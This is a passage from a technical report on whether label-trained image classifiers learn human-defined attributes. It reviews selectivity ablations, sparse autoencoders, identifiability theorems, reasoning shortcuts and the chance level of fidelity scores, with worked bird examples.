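The first block, a single layer of filters, already reaches 90% for colour, so this result depends little on what the network learned about objects. The result for patterns is more informative about learning, because patterns become readable only in later blocks. The drop for colour in the last block matters for any method that reads only the end of the network, as a normal classification head does, because "yellow" may be clearer several layers earlier.

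### Does accuracy depend on selective units?

If single units were what mattered, removing the most specialised ones should do the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this for units specialised in one class. They took a unit's mean activity on the class that activates it most, μ_max, and its mean activity on all other classes, μ_rest:

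selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if every class activates the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it at all.

Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test pictures rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to this rise, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

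This is consistent with the ski resort experiment of Bau and colleagues, who measured the damage to one class at a time. An average over all classes hides that damage. Removing units can also fail to reveal a feature if the network has several copies of it.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by changing selectivity during training. They minimised

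cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. They trained 20 networks per setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet18 without the extra term had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when the penalty reduced selectivity by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, and at α = 5 the ResNet18's accuracy was about 25%.

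To check whether the penalised networks had only moved their selectivity into mixtures, as in units A and B, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. In most layers, this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so those layers had really become less selective. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so much of the class information close to the output may have moved from single units into combinations, where a classification head reads it.

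These experiments provide little evidence about attributes. If 100 of 200 bird species have striped wings, a unit that is 1 for every striped bird and 0 for every other bird detects the attribute perfectly, but its selectivity is only 0.34. A unit that responds only to cactus wrens has a selectivity of 1. A penalty on selectivity could therefore remove wren detectors and leave stripe detectors in place. Low selectivity doesn't indicate an attribute detector either, since a unit that is equally active on every picture scores 0. Morcos and colleagues state that they did not measure selectivity for features, and that their results may not carry over to it. The experiments do show that accurate classification doesn't need units that each stand for one class. The damage from forcing selectivity up also fits the idea that classifiers benefit from features several classes share, which include attributes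 but also features that have no name.

### Unmixing a layer after training

If concepts lie in mixtures of units, researchers can try to separate them afterwards. They freeze the classifier, run many images through it and record one layer's activity in a table A, with a row for each image or image patch and a column for each unit. The extraction uses no attribute annotations, and usually no class labels either. It looks for a list of directions D, called a dictionary, and amounts Z such that each row of A is roughly a weighted sum of the directions:

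minimise ‖A − ZD‖²

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, point out that the common extraction methods all solve this problem and differ only in what they require of Z and D. The four birds show how much the requirement matters:

| Method | Requirement | Result for units A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | each image gets exactly one direction | four clusters, one for each kind of bird |
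| Principal component analysis | the directions are perpendicular | undetermined if the four kinds are equally common |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | no negative numbers in Z or D | units A and B themselves |
| Sparse autoencoder | few directions are active for any one image | depends on how many directions it has |

None of the first three methods is sure to find "striped", although a weighted sum reads it perfectly.

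A sparse autoencoder processes the recorded activity a of one image at a time, in four steps:

1. An encoder computes a list of features, z = ReLU(Wa + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list is usually longer than the number of units.
2. A sparsity rule leaves few features active. One version, TopK, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Another adds a cost λ × (sum of the features) to the loss.
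3. A decoder rebuilds the activity as â = zD + c, where c is a fixed baseline.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to lower the reconstruction loss ‖a − â‖², plus the sparsity cost if there is one.

For the four birds, let the baseline be (0, 1). With two directions available, (1, 1) can stand for stripes and (1, −1) for yellow, and a striped yellow bird has both features active. With a third direction available, (1, 0) can stand for "striped and yellow" on its own, so no bird needs more than one feature. The sparsity penalty is lower for this second solution. If every direction has length 1, the feature values for a striped yellow bird add up to 2.00, compared with 2.83 in the first solution. But the feature that meant "striped" now means "striped and not yellow", so it misses half of the striped birds and has an F1 of 0.67, worse than the raw unit A.

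### Extracted features from label-trained classifiers

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, applied sparse autoencoders to networks trained on the CUB birds and on ImageNet. They compared the features with those of a concept bottleneck model, a classifier trained on concept annotations that must predict the concepts before it predicts the class. As a baseline, they also used a sparse autoencoder with random weights. The results for CUB were:

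| Measure | ResNet-50, trained autoencoder | ResNet-50, random | Vision transformer, trained autoencoder | Vision transformer, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in concept scores that all features together predict (R²) | 0.957 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.707 |
| Agreement on the 20 most active concepts per image (F1) | 0.092 | 0.060 | 0.129 | 0.073 |
| Average alignment of single features with concepts | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

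A linear rule can predict the bird concepts almost completely from all of the autoencoder's features at once, but it can do nearly as well from a random autoencoder's features. The information was therefore already in the layer, and the autoencoder only rearranged it. Single features match concepts weakly, and in the vision transformer their average alignment is no better than random. An average over thousands of features can hide a few good matches, since most features may correspond to nothing on the concept list. On ImageNet, the trained autoencoder did clearly better than the random one, with an R² of 0.71 versus 0.32 and an alignment of 0.21 versus 0.10 for the ResNet-50.

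The type of autoencoder also mattered. On the same ResNet-50 for birds, six types had R² values from 0.69 to 0.98 and F1 values from 0.05 to 0.10. Allowing more features to be active improved concept prediction but made single directions match the concepts less well. Rocchi and colleagues recommend a middle setting, which is sensible if the aim is to recover known concepts. But this uses the human list of concepts to help choose the autoencoder, so the match is no longer independent evidence that the network learned those concepts.

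### A different seed, a different dictionary

Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the directions from two runs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall, and averaged the cosine of the angle between partners, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, the average was about 0.5. They interpreted this as half of the concepts surviving a change of seed, but the average could also be 0.5 if every direction shifted by 60 degrees and no concept survived.

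Counting matching pairs avoids this ambiguity. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features recurred across random seeds in an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. According to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), two features usually count as a match if the encoder and the decoder both pair them and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

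Neither figure comes from a classifier trained on labels, so the share for a bird classifier could be higher or lower. Rocchi and colleagues used three seeds on such classifiers, and their scores hardly changed (the R² for birds on the ResNet-50 varied by about 0.005). Stable scores don't show whether the same features recurred across seeds, because two different dictionaries can predict the same concepts equally well.

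Stability also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability rose with more training when 64 or 128 features could be active at once, but stayed near zero with 256. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder learning separately, and reports better agreement between seeds when training aligns them.

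To make the directions more stable across training runs, Fel and colleagues required each one to be an average of real activations, and they reported a large improvement. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the runs agreed largely because they all started from the same dictionary and never moved far from it.

### Discovered or imposed?

One interpretation is that extraction uncovers features the network learned and stored in mixed form. The best support comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which trained autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A large group of features recurred across seeds for the trained model, but almost none did for the random copy. If the extractor alone produced the features, training the model should not have made such a difference.

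The other reading is that the extractor's assumptions produce the features. Autoencoders on the random GPT-2 could still score highly when an automatic method wrote a description of each feature and tested that description. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a network learned a concept. Paulo and Belrose conclude that extracted features are a practical way to divide up a layer's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

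In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat concepts as hidden quantities that generate the activations. Two different sets of concepts can generate exactly the same activations, in which case no amount of data is enough to tell which set is right. The concepts are uniquely determined, apart from their numbering and scale, if the assumptions rule out every other way of converting one set into another.

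For the kind of model behind sparse autoencoders, the decomposition into concepts is unique under three conditions. First, the activations must be exact weighted sums of the concept directions. Second, at most s concepts may be active at once, and every combination of up to s concepts must occur. Third, the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, must be greater than 2s. The factor of two is needed because if two different lists of s concepts gave the same activations, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero. The three directions for stripes, yellow and a crest have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only one active concept at a time. With two active concepts, a striped yellow bird produces the same activations as a bird with a crest of strength −1.

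Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the spark condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training, but computing the spark exactly is impractical for a large dictionary. A simple lower bound on the spark is 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest cosine between any two directions. For this bound to certify an autoencoder with 64 active features, every pair of directions would have to be almost perpendicular, with a cosine below about 0.008. Real dictionaries may not need so strict a test. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that standard autoencoders are unstable, but reports that small changes to the design and training make the features nearly unique.

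Bird attributes would also make the other conditions hard to meet. For example, few birds have many of CUB's belly colours at once, so most combinations of those colours never occur.

Uniqueness also depends on the assumptions. If an extractor allows only one active feature per bird, the unique answer for the layer with units A and B is "striped and yellow", "striped and not yellow" and "yellow and not striped". The extractor could return these three features with every seed, and none of them would be "striped". Stability is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the network learned a particular feature. Intervening on the feature as well would make the case stronger.

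Most methods for extracting concepts also use only the network's activations, not the class labels it was trained on. Squires and Ravikumar name class labels as one kind of weak supervision that could make the extracted concepts unique under looser assumptions.

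## What can class labels determine, and what do they leave open?

Suppose that eight bird species differ in three yes-or-no attributes, and that each combination of the three belongs to one species:

| Species | Striped | Yellow | Crest | Exactly one of striped and yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
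| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A network with three yes-or-no features can identify all eight species if it gives each one a different three-bit code. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to do this. Many differ only trivially, in the order of the features (3! = 6 options) or in which value of each feature is called "yes" (2³ = 8 options). Dividing by 6 × 8 = 48 leaves 840 different sets of features, one of which is the human set (striped, yellow and crest). A decision tree can identify every species by testing the three features in any of these sets one after another.

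The last column of the table shows a new feature, "exactly one of striped and yellow". If it replaces "yellow" in the human set, the three features still separate all eight species. Once a tree has tested for stripes, the new feature determines the colour. But on its own, the new feature agrees with "yellow" for only four of the eight species, which is no better than chance.

Of the 840 sets, 647 contain none of the three human attributes, 171 contain one and 21 contain two. A set picked at random would contain 0.26 of them on average. The class labels give no reason to prefer any set, so if networks do learn the human attributes, something other than the labels must be the cause.

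A network may be more likely to learn features that are easy to compute from pixels. Computing "exactly one of striped and yellow" takes more work than detecting yellow, because the network has to detect both markings and then compare them. This makes the human set of features more likely only if people have named the properties that are easiest to compute. A rival feature could be even easier to compute if it happened to coincide with, say, a typical background.

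Sparsity is another candidate, but it makes no difference in this example because every feature in all 840 sets is present in exactly four species. It matters when attributes are rare. If 10% of birds are striped and 10% are yellow, independently of each other, then 18% have exactly one of the two attributes, so a sparsity penalty favours "yellow" over "exactly one". But if a spare feature is available, the penalty can also split "striped" into two features, as in the sparse autoencoder example.

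Adding classes can increase the number of possible sets, which rises from 840 to about 54 billion with four attributes and 16 species. Extra classes do help when the features are continuous and the head is linear, because each class then adds an equation that the features must satisfy.

### Two networks that give the same probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out what these equations imply. Let f(x) be the list of M features that a network computes just before its linear head, and let w_a be the head's weights for class a. The score for class a is w_a · f(x), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the probabilities of two classes removes the normalising sum, so

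log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (w_a − w_b) · f(x)

Now suppose a second network, with features f′ and weights w′, gives the same probabilities for every picture. Then

(w_a − w_b) · f(x) = (w′_a − w′_b) · f′(x)

for every pair of classes. If M of the weight differences are independent in both networks, these equations have only one solution: f′(x) = A f(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every picture. In the language of this field, the features are identifiable up to a linear map.

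This rules out the rival from the bird example, since no weighted sum of "striped" and "yellow" gives "exactly one of the two". It still allows mixed units such as s + r and s − r, which suit a linear head but not a decision tree.

The theorem needs at least M + 1 classes, and many real classifiers have fewer. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features before its head, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the CUB bird dataset only 200.

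Roeder and colleagues checked the result on points in a plane divided into 18 classes. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map could align the features of two separately trained networks almost perfectly. They also compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 and found that features from the last layer were more linearly related across models than features from earlier layers. They did not test classifiers trained on labelled photographs. The theorem only relates the features of one network to those of another, so both networks could have features that no person would recognise.

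### From agreement to recovery

To show that networks recover the real factors behind a picture, a theorem has to assume something about how pictures arise. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, make four main assumptions:

1. Each picture comes from d hidden factors, which together form a point z on a sphere of radius 1.
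2. Each class has a centre v on the sphere, and its pictures scatter around that centre with a density proportional to exp(κ v · z). A larger κ means a tighter cluster.
3. Different values of the factors always produce different pictures.
4. All classes are equally common, and their centres are spread out enough to cover every direction, which takes at least d + 1 classes.

Under these assumptions, if a network with a linear head reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, its features are a linear function of the true factors.

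The proof resembles the argument for two networks. At the lowest possible loss, the network's probabilities equal the true ones. By Bayes' rule, the true log-ratio for classes a and b is κ(v_a − v_b) · z. Setting this equal to the network's log-ratio gives

(w_a − w_b) · f(x) = κ(v_a − v_b) · z

and with enough classes, f(x) must be a linear function of z. The true factors take the place of the second network.

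The proof doesn't depend on what the classes mean, so Reizinger and colleagues conclude that almost any classification task that fits the assumptions would work. However, the proof requires the classes to overlap. The odds of one species against another have to change gradually as the factors change, because those odds are the network's only information about z.

In simulations, the researchers generated data from known factors, trained a network on class labels, and measured how much of the variation in the factors a linear rule could predict from the network's features. The baseline had 5 factors, 100 classes and κ = 10.

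| Setting | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.8% |
| 10 factors | 97.2% |
| 20 factors | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| 1,000 classes | 99.8% |
| Tightly clustered classes (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
| Normal distribution around the centres | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution around the centres | 85.4% |

Replacing up to 80% of the labels with random ones hardly reduced the fit. The low scores for 20 factors and for tight clusters don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the lowest possible loss. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that coarse features already bring the loss close to its minimum, leaving a signal too weak to detect above the noise from random batches of training examples. They got better results with larger batches. The same problem may arise with birds, since describing a bird surely takes more than 20 factors, and photographs of one species can look much alike.

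Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks on image collections with known factors, most of them computer-generated, using only the object's category as the label. They then tried to predict the other factors from the trained networks with a linear rule. For a ResNet18 trained on the Shapes 3D collection, predictions of object size had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, compared with 0.21 for predictions made directly from the pixels. For horizontal position in photographs of a robot arm's workspace, the correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.14 from pixels.

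These results are good evidence that a classifier's features can carry information that its labels don't specify, but the theorem doesn't fully explain them. One of the collections, dSprites, has only three shapes, so the labels could determine at most two independent combinations of factors. Yet a linear rule could predict size, horizontal position and vertical position from the ResNet18's features with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Some of this information probably survived because nothing in the network removed it. The comparison didn't include an untrained network as a baseline.

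The test on photographs did include untrained networks. It used ImageNet-X, in which annotators marked how ImageNet pictures depart from the typical case, for instance by being darker. Linear classifiers predicted most of these factors from a trained ResNet-50 and a trained vision transformer significantly better than chance. They also predicted some, such as "darker" and "brighter", from untrained networks or raw pixels. Beating chance is a much weaker result than the near-perfect fit in the simulations. Reizinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the annotated factors are probably not the true ones.

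### Nearly the same predictions, different features

The theorems assume that two networks give exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two networks whose probabilities match only approximately can have very different features.

The eight species show how. Suppose a head gives each species a score of 5 for every feature on which its code matches the picture. For a bird of species 8, which is striped, yellow and crested, this gives the correct species a probability of 0.980, whether the network uses "yellow" or "exactly one of the two". The two networks differ only in the remaining 2%:

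| Species | Probability with "yellow" | Probability with "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (striped, yellow, crest) | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 4 (yellow, crest) | 0.0066 | 0.00004 |
| 2 (crest only) | 0.00004 | 0.0066 |

Both networks have a loss of 0.02 on every picture. Doubling the scores reduces both losses to about 0.0001 but leaves the features as different as before. Exact agreement would rule out one of the networks, but nearly all of the evidence for choosing between them is in the odds of species to which both assign low probability. A photograph labelled only "species 8" doesn't show which other species should rank second.

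Nielsen and colleagues built their general proof the same way, by rearranging which class occupies which direction and then making the weights larger. In a numerical example, they measured the gap between two networks' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. As the weights grew, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear correlation between the two sets of features stayed at about 0.001.

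They also found this kind of rearrangement when they trained a ResNet18 with only two features before its head on CIFAR-10 several times. In one run, the pictures of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another between those of automobiles and horses. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the average linear correlation between their features was only 0.55. Their predictions were not nearly identical, though, since the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1. Two features are also very few for ten classes, and in separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar features.

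Nielsen and colleagues propose a stricter measure of distance between networks, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so gives weight to unlikely classes. They prove that two networks that are close by this measure must have similar features. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for this guarantee to apply. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that results like Reizinger and colleagues' may need further assumptions before they apply to networks trained in practice.

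### Variation that the labels don't reward

When training continues after a network classifies its training pictures correctly, the last-layer features of each class tend to converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes tend to become equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse.

The equation for log-ratios explains why confident predictions push in this direction. If two photographs of cactus wrens get the same probability for every species, then (w_a − w_b) · f(x) is the same for both photographs and for every pair of species. The part of the features that the head uses must therefore be identical too. If the bird's crest is raised in one photograph and flat in the other, that part of the features does not encode the difference.

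Collapse preserves an attribute that all members of a species share, but gives it no special status. If eight species, four of them striped, sit at equally distant points, a linear probe can separate the striped species perfectly. It can do the same for any of the other 34 ways to divide the species into two groups of four. AwA2's species-level attributes are a lenient test for the same reason.

Complete collapse is an idealisation. The ImageNet-X factors describe how pictures of the same class can differ, and linear classifiers could still predict many of them from the layer before the head. Earlier layers can keep more of this information, as they did for clothing colour in the study by Baloian and colleagues. But the pressure to discard differences within a class grows as the network becomes more certain, so the most accurate features for identifying species are not necessarily the best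 for describing individual birds.

### Enough units, and one factor per unit

Even the ideal theorem leaves factors mixed across units. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) looked for conditions under which single units would carry single factors. They assume that the true log-odds of the classes are linear in the hidden factors, and define n′ as the number of independent combinations of factors that affect these odds. Since only differences between classes matter, n′ is at most the number of classes minus one. CUB has 200 bird species, so its class labels can determine at most 199 combinations, while it lists 312 attributes (though many of these exclude one another).

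If a network has at least n′ units before its head and reaches the lowest possible loss, the part of its features that the head uses is a linear function of the factors. The rest can contain anything. Unlike the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, this result does not require more classes than units.

With fewer than n′ units, the best features are generally not linear in the factors. Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8 and 64 classes, comparing a linear encoder with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear encoder made better predictions with 2, 4 or 6 units, and both were almost perfect with 8 or 10.

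Single units correspond to single factors under stronger conditions. The factors and the units' activity must never be negative, there must be exactly as many units as factors, and training must select the network with the least total activity among all those with the lowest loss. The theorem measures activity by its average square and holds the variation within classes fixed, so the network can't lower the total by scaling all activity down. It also assumes that each factor follows an exponential distribution within a class, independently of the others.

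Mixing factors in one unit raises its average squared activity. If two factors, s and y, each have a mean and variance of 1 within a class, a unit that carries only s has an average square of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that carries the mixture (s + y)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of √2, so its average square is 1 + 2 = 3. With negative weights, a mixture such as s − y could have a mean of zero and reduce activity. Because the weights cannot be negative, activity is lowest when each unit carries one factor.

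This could help explain why, in Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, single units matched far more concepts than random mixtures of units did. Networks like theirs usually have non-negative units and are usually trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also tends to keep activity low. But nobody knows how many factors lie behind a photograph, so we can't check whether a real layer has the right number of units.

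In Zhou and Klindt's simulations with five factors, training without weight decay didn't reliably find the aligned solution. On an alignment scale from 0 to 1, only three of ten runs reached 0.90 within a million updates. With the strongest weight decay they tried, all ten did, and the median final score was 0.987.

They then broke the assumptions one at a time, keeping the strong weight decay. Correlated factors did little harm, with a score of 0.97 at a correlation of 0.5. The score was still 0.968 when units could go negative, so non-negative units seem less important in practice than in the proof. But when factors had a random sign half of the time, the score fell to 0.05. Alignment therefore depends on factors that are absent or present to some degree, like stripes, rather than factors that have two opposite directions, like a tilt to the left or right.

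A further theorem applies when the labels depend on fewer combinations of factors than there are factors. The learned features still contain enough information to recover every factor if only a few are active in any picture and the combinations satisfy the spark condition described earlier. Zhou and Klindt simulated 16 factors and 8 units. A sparse method given the learned mixing matrix recovered the factors almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which like a sparse autoencoder uses only the activations, reached an alignment of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and clearly lower alignment when two or three were.

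The true factors are unknown for real networks, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If readable units represent true factors, other networks should have units that represent the same ones. For each unit, they compared readability, measured with Zimmermann and colleagues' score, with the unit's strongest correlation with any unit in another network. More readable units had closer counterparts in all 12 comparisons among four vision networks. The pattern was weaker in language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations between the two measures were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

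The result for vision networks is consistent with the theory, but other explanations fit it too. For example, a unit that detects a simple colour would be easy to interpret and common across networks, whatever the training objective. One of the four networks, DINOv2, was trained without class labels, so the agreement between the networks can't depend entirely on labels.

### Whose factors?

Each of these theorems assumes a set of factors and proves that those factors can be recovered. In the model of Reizinger and colleagues, rotating all the factors and class centres together gives another description of the same data that fits the assumptions equally well, so "striped" and "yellow" are no more the true factors than two mixtures of them. Zhou and Klindt's conditions remove this freedom by selecting factors that are non-negative and independent within a class, but human attributes need not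 be. For example, wings and feathers always occur together, and CUB's belly colours mostly exclude one another. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their theory is whether a true set of sparse factors exists, and suggest that the question may be philosophical.

### Unintended concepts that fit a known rule

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. Researchers in this field build classifiers in which people supply the rule that leads from concepts to labels, so the network only has to learn the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed that even with a correct rule and unlimited data, the network may learn reasoning shortcuts, which are concepts that fit all the labels as well as possible but differ from the intended ones.

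In one example, a car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light always makes the right decision. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of solutions. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the known rule. The number of solutions is the number of maps α for which

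β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

With only two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian", there are four kinds of scene. The network must report an empty road correctly, because every other combination means "stop". For each of the other three scenes, it can report any of the three "stop" combinations. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. The formula assumes that a picture determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the label. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) explains the same count, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) stresses that shortcuts can occur even with complete rules and noiseless labels.

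In the eight-bird example, if a field guide states which combination of attributes belongs to which species, only the correct map fits, because no two combinations share a label. But such a guide is itself a form of attribute annotation, much like AwA2's table of animals and properties.

A network trained on class labels alone has to learn the rule as well. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended the formula to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They count every combination of a concept set and a rule that fits the labels, then subtract those that differ from the intended combination only by renaming or changes such as swapping yes and no. For the eight birds, that gives 40,320 − 48 = 40,272 joint shortcuts. Dividing by 48 gives the 839 rivals to the human set.

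The shortcut results and the linear theorems don't contradict each other, because they apply to different settings. The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues applies to continuous features, a linear head and classes whose odds change gradually. The shortcut counts apply to discrete concepts that determine the label with certainty, and a head that can compute any function of them. The method of Ali and colleagues uses discrete features and a decision tree, so it is closer to the setting of the shortcut counts.

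Bortolotti and colleagues also give an example in which ease of computation favours the wrong concepts. A network sees two handwritten digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. It could learn to recognise all ten digits, but it only needs to tell odd digits from even ones. If the training data never includes an even digit followed by an odd one, the network can also learn to subtract the second parity from the first, which gives wrong answers for exactly the missing pairs. In their experiments, the learned heads were often much simpler than the true rule. A preference for simplicity therefore favours human concepts only when no simpler concepts fit the labels.

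Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that deciding whether a rule has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no method can check every rule efficiently unless P = NP. They also show that, for one-to-one maps, a rule can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two concept values never turns one valid map into another. This condition is not sufficient, as they show with a counterexample. When their method finds shortcuts, it adds constraints until only one map remains.

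Marconato and colleagues compared several ways to reduce the number of solutions. Training the network to reconstruct its input forces it to give different reports for different scenes, which reduces the 27 maps for the car to six. Labelling some concepts directly removes more. Another option is to train on several tasks that share concepts. For example, two digits that add up to 5 could be 1 and 4 or 2 and 3, but if the same digits must also multiply to 6, only 2 and 3 remain.

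These remedies are much less effective when the network also learns the rule. The 840 sets of bird features already give every species a different code, so reconstructing the species' attributes would not exclude any of them. A second task, such as predicting diet, would not exclude any either if diet depends only on the species, because a new tree could compute diet from any of the 840 sets. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concludes that, in general, labels alone cannot identify the correct concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the intended concepts and rule can be recovered under certain conditions, but in their experiments existing methods often failed to meet those conditions, even with several remedies combined.

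## How are learned features compared with human-defined attributes?

Ali and colleagues use a fidelity score, which is high when single features match single attributes. But features unrelated to the attributes would score about 0.27 on a list like CUB's, and about 0.5 or more on a list whose attributes are more common. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated features would score on the same test.

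### How the fidelity score works

The score compares yes-or-no values, so Ali and colleagues first convert each discrete feature into a set of indicators. A feature with 16 levels gives 32 of them: "equals 0", "does not equal 0", "equals 1" and so on. The calculation then has four steps:

1. For every attribute and indicator, compute the F1 score of the pair, then compute it again with the second member flipped, so that yes becomes no. Keep the higher value.
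2. For each attribute, take the best value over all indicators. Average these over the attributes.
3. For each indicator, take the best value over all attributes. Average these over the indicators.
4. Take the harmonic mean of the two averages.

With attributes a₁ to aₙ and indicators b₁ to b_d, this is

r(u, v) = max{F1(u, v), F1(u, not v)}

A = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ r(aᵢ, bⱼ)

B = (1/d) Σⱼ maxᵢ r(bⱼ, aᵢ)

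fidelity = 2AB / (A + B)

The flip is there because it doesn't matter whether a network encodes "striped" as yes or no. The average A measures how much of the human list the network's features cover. A network with thousands of features could score high on A by chance, so B measures how many of its features correspond to anything on the list. B therefore counts a sensible concept as a failure if no annotator listed it.

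Take ten photographs, three attributes and four yes-or-no features, W to Z:

| | Present in photographs | Best match | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 1, 2, 3, 4 | W | 1.00 |
| Yellow | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | not X | 1.00 |
| Crest | 9, 10 | X | 0.57 |
| Feature W | 1, 2, 3, 4 | striped | 1.00 |
| Feature X | 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 | not yellow | 1.00 |
| Feature Y | all ten | not crest | 0.89 |
| Feature Z | 1, 10 | not yellow | 0.57 |

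The attributes average 0.857 and the features average 0.865, so the fidelity is 0.86. Feature X is the best match for both yellow and crest, which the score allows. Feature Y is on in every photograph and so carries no information, but it scores 0.89 because eight of the ten birds have no crest. Without Y, the overall score would be slightly lower.

### What unrelated features would score

Ali and colleagues do not give the F1 score expected by chance, so the estimates below were calculated for this report. If an attribute is present in a fraction p of the photographs, an indicator is on in a fraction q, and the two are independent, both occur in a fraction pq. The F1 score is then 2pq/(p + q).

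A prevalence of 10% is a reasonable guess for attributes in CUB. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which trained networks to predict 112 of the 312 bird attributes, gives an average present-to-absent ratio of about 1 to 9. If the levels of a 16-level feature occur equally often, each "equals" indicator is on in 1/16 of the photographs (6.25%), and each "does not equal" indicator is on in 15/16 (93.75%).

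- From attributes to features, the best match is a "does not equal" indicator, with 2 × 0.1 × 0.9375 / 1.0375 ≈ 0.18.
- From features to attributes, a "does not equal" indicator matches the absence of an attribute, which holds in 90% of photographs, with an F1 of 0.92. An "equals" indicator reaches only 0.12. Half of the indicators are of each kind, so the average is 0.52.
- The harmonic mean of 0.18 and 0.52 is about 0.27.

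One of the paper's baselines, a soft decision tree whose tests give probabilities instead of firm answers, comes close to this level. On CUB it identified only 9.8% of the birds correctly, yet its fidelity was 33.01 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100, compared with 42.58 for the best method. On AwA2 it identified 7.2% of the animals correctly and scored 66.17. The tree did better than guessing, which would give 0.5% accuracy on CUB and 2% on AwA2, but a score of 66.17 doesn't mean that it learned two-thirds of what people know about animals.

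AwA2 scores are higher partly because attributes such as "tail" and "walks" apply to many of its animals. The chance level depends strongly on prevalence:

| Attribute prevalence | Attributes to features, 16 levels | Features to attributes, 16 levels | Fidelity, 16 levels | Fidelity, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
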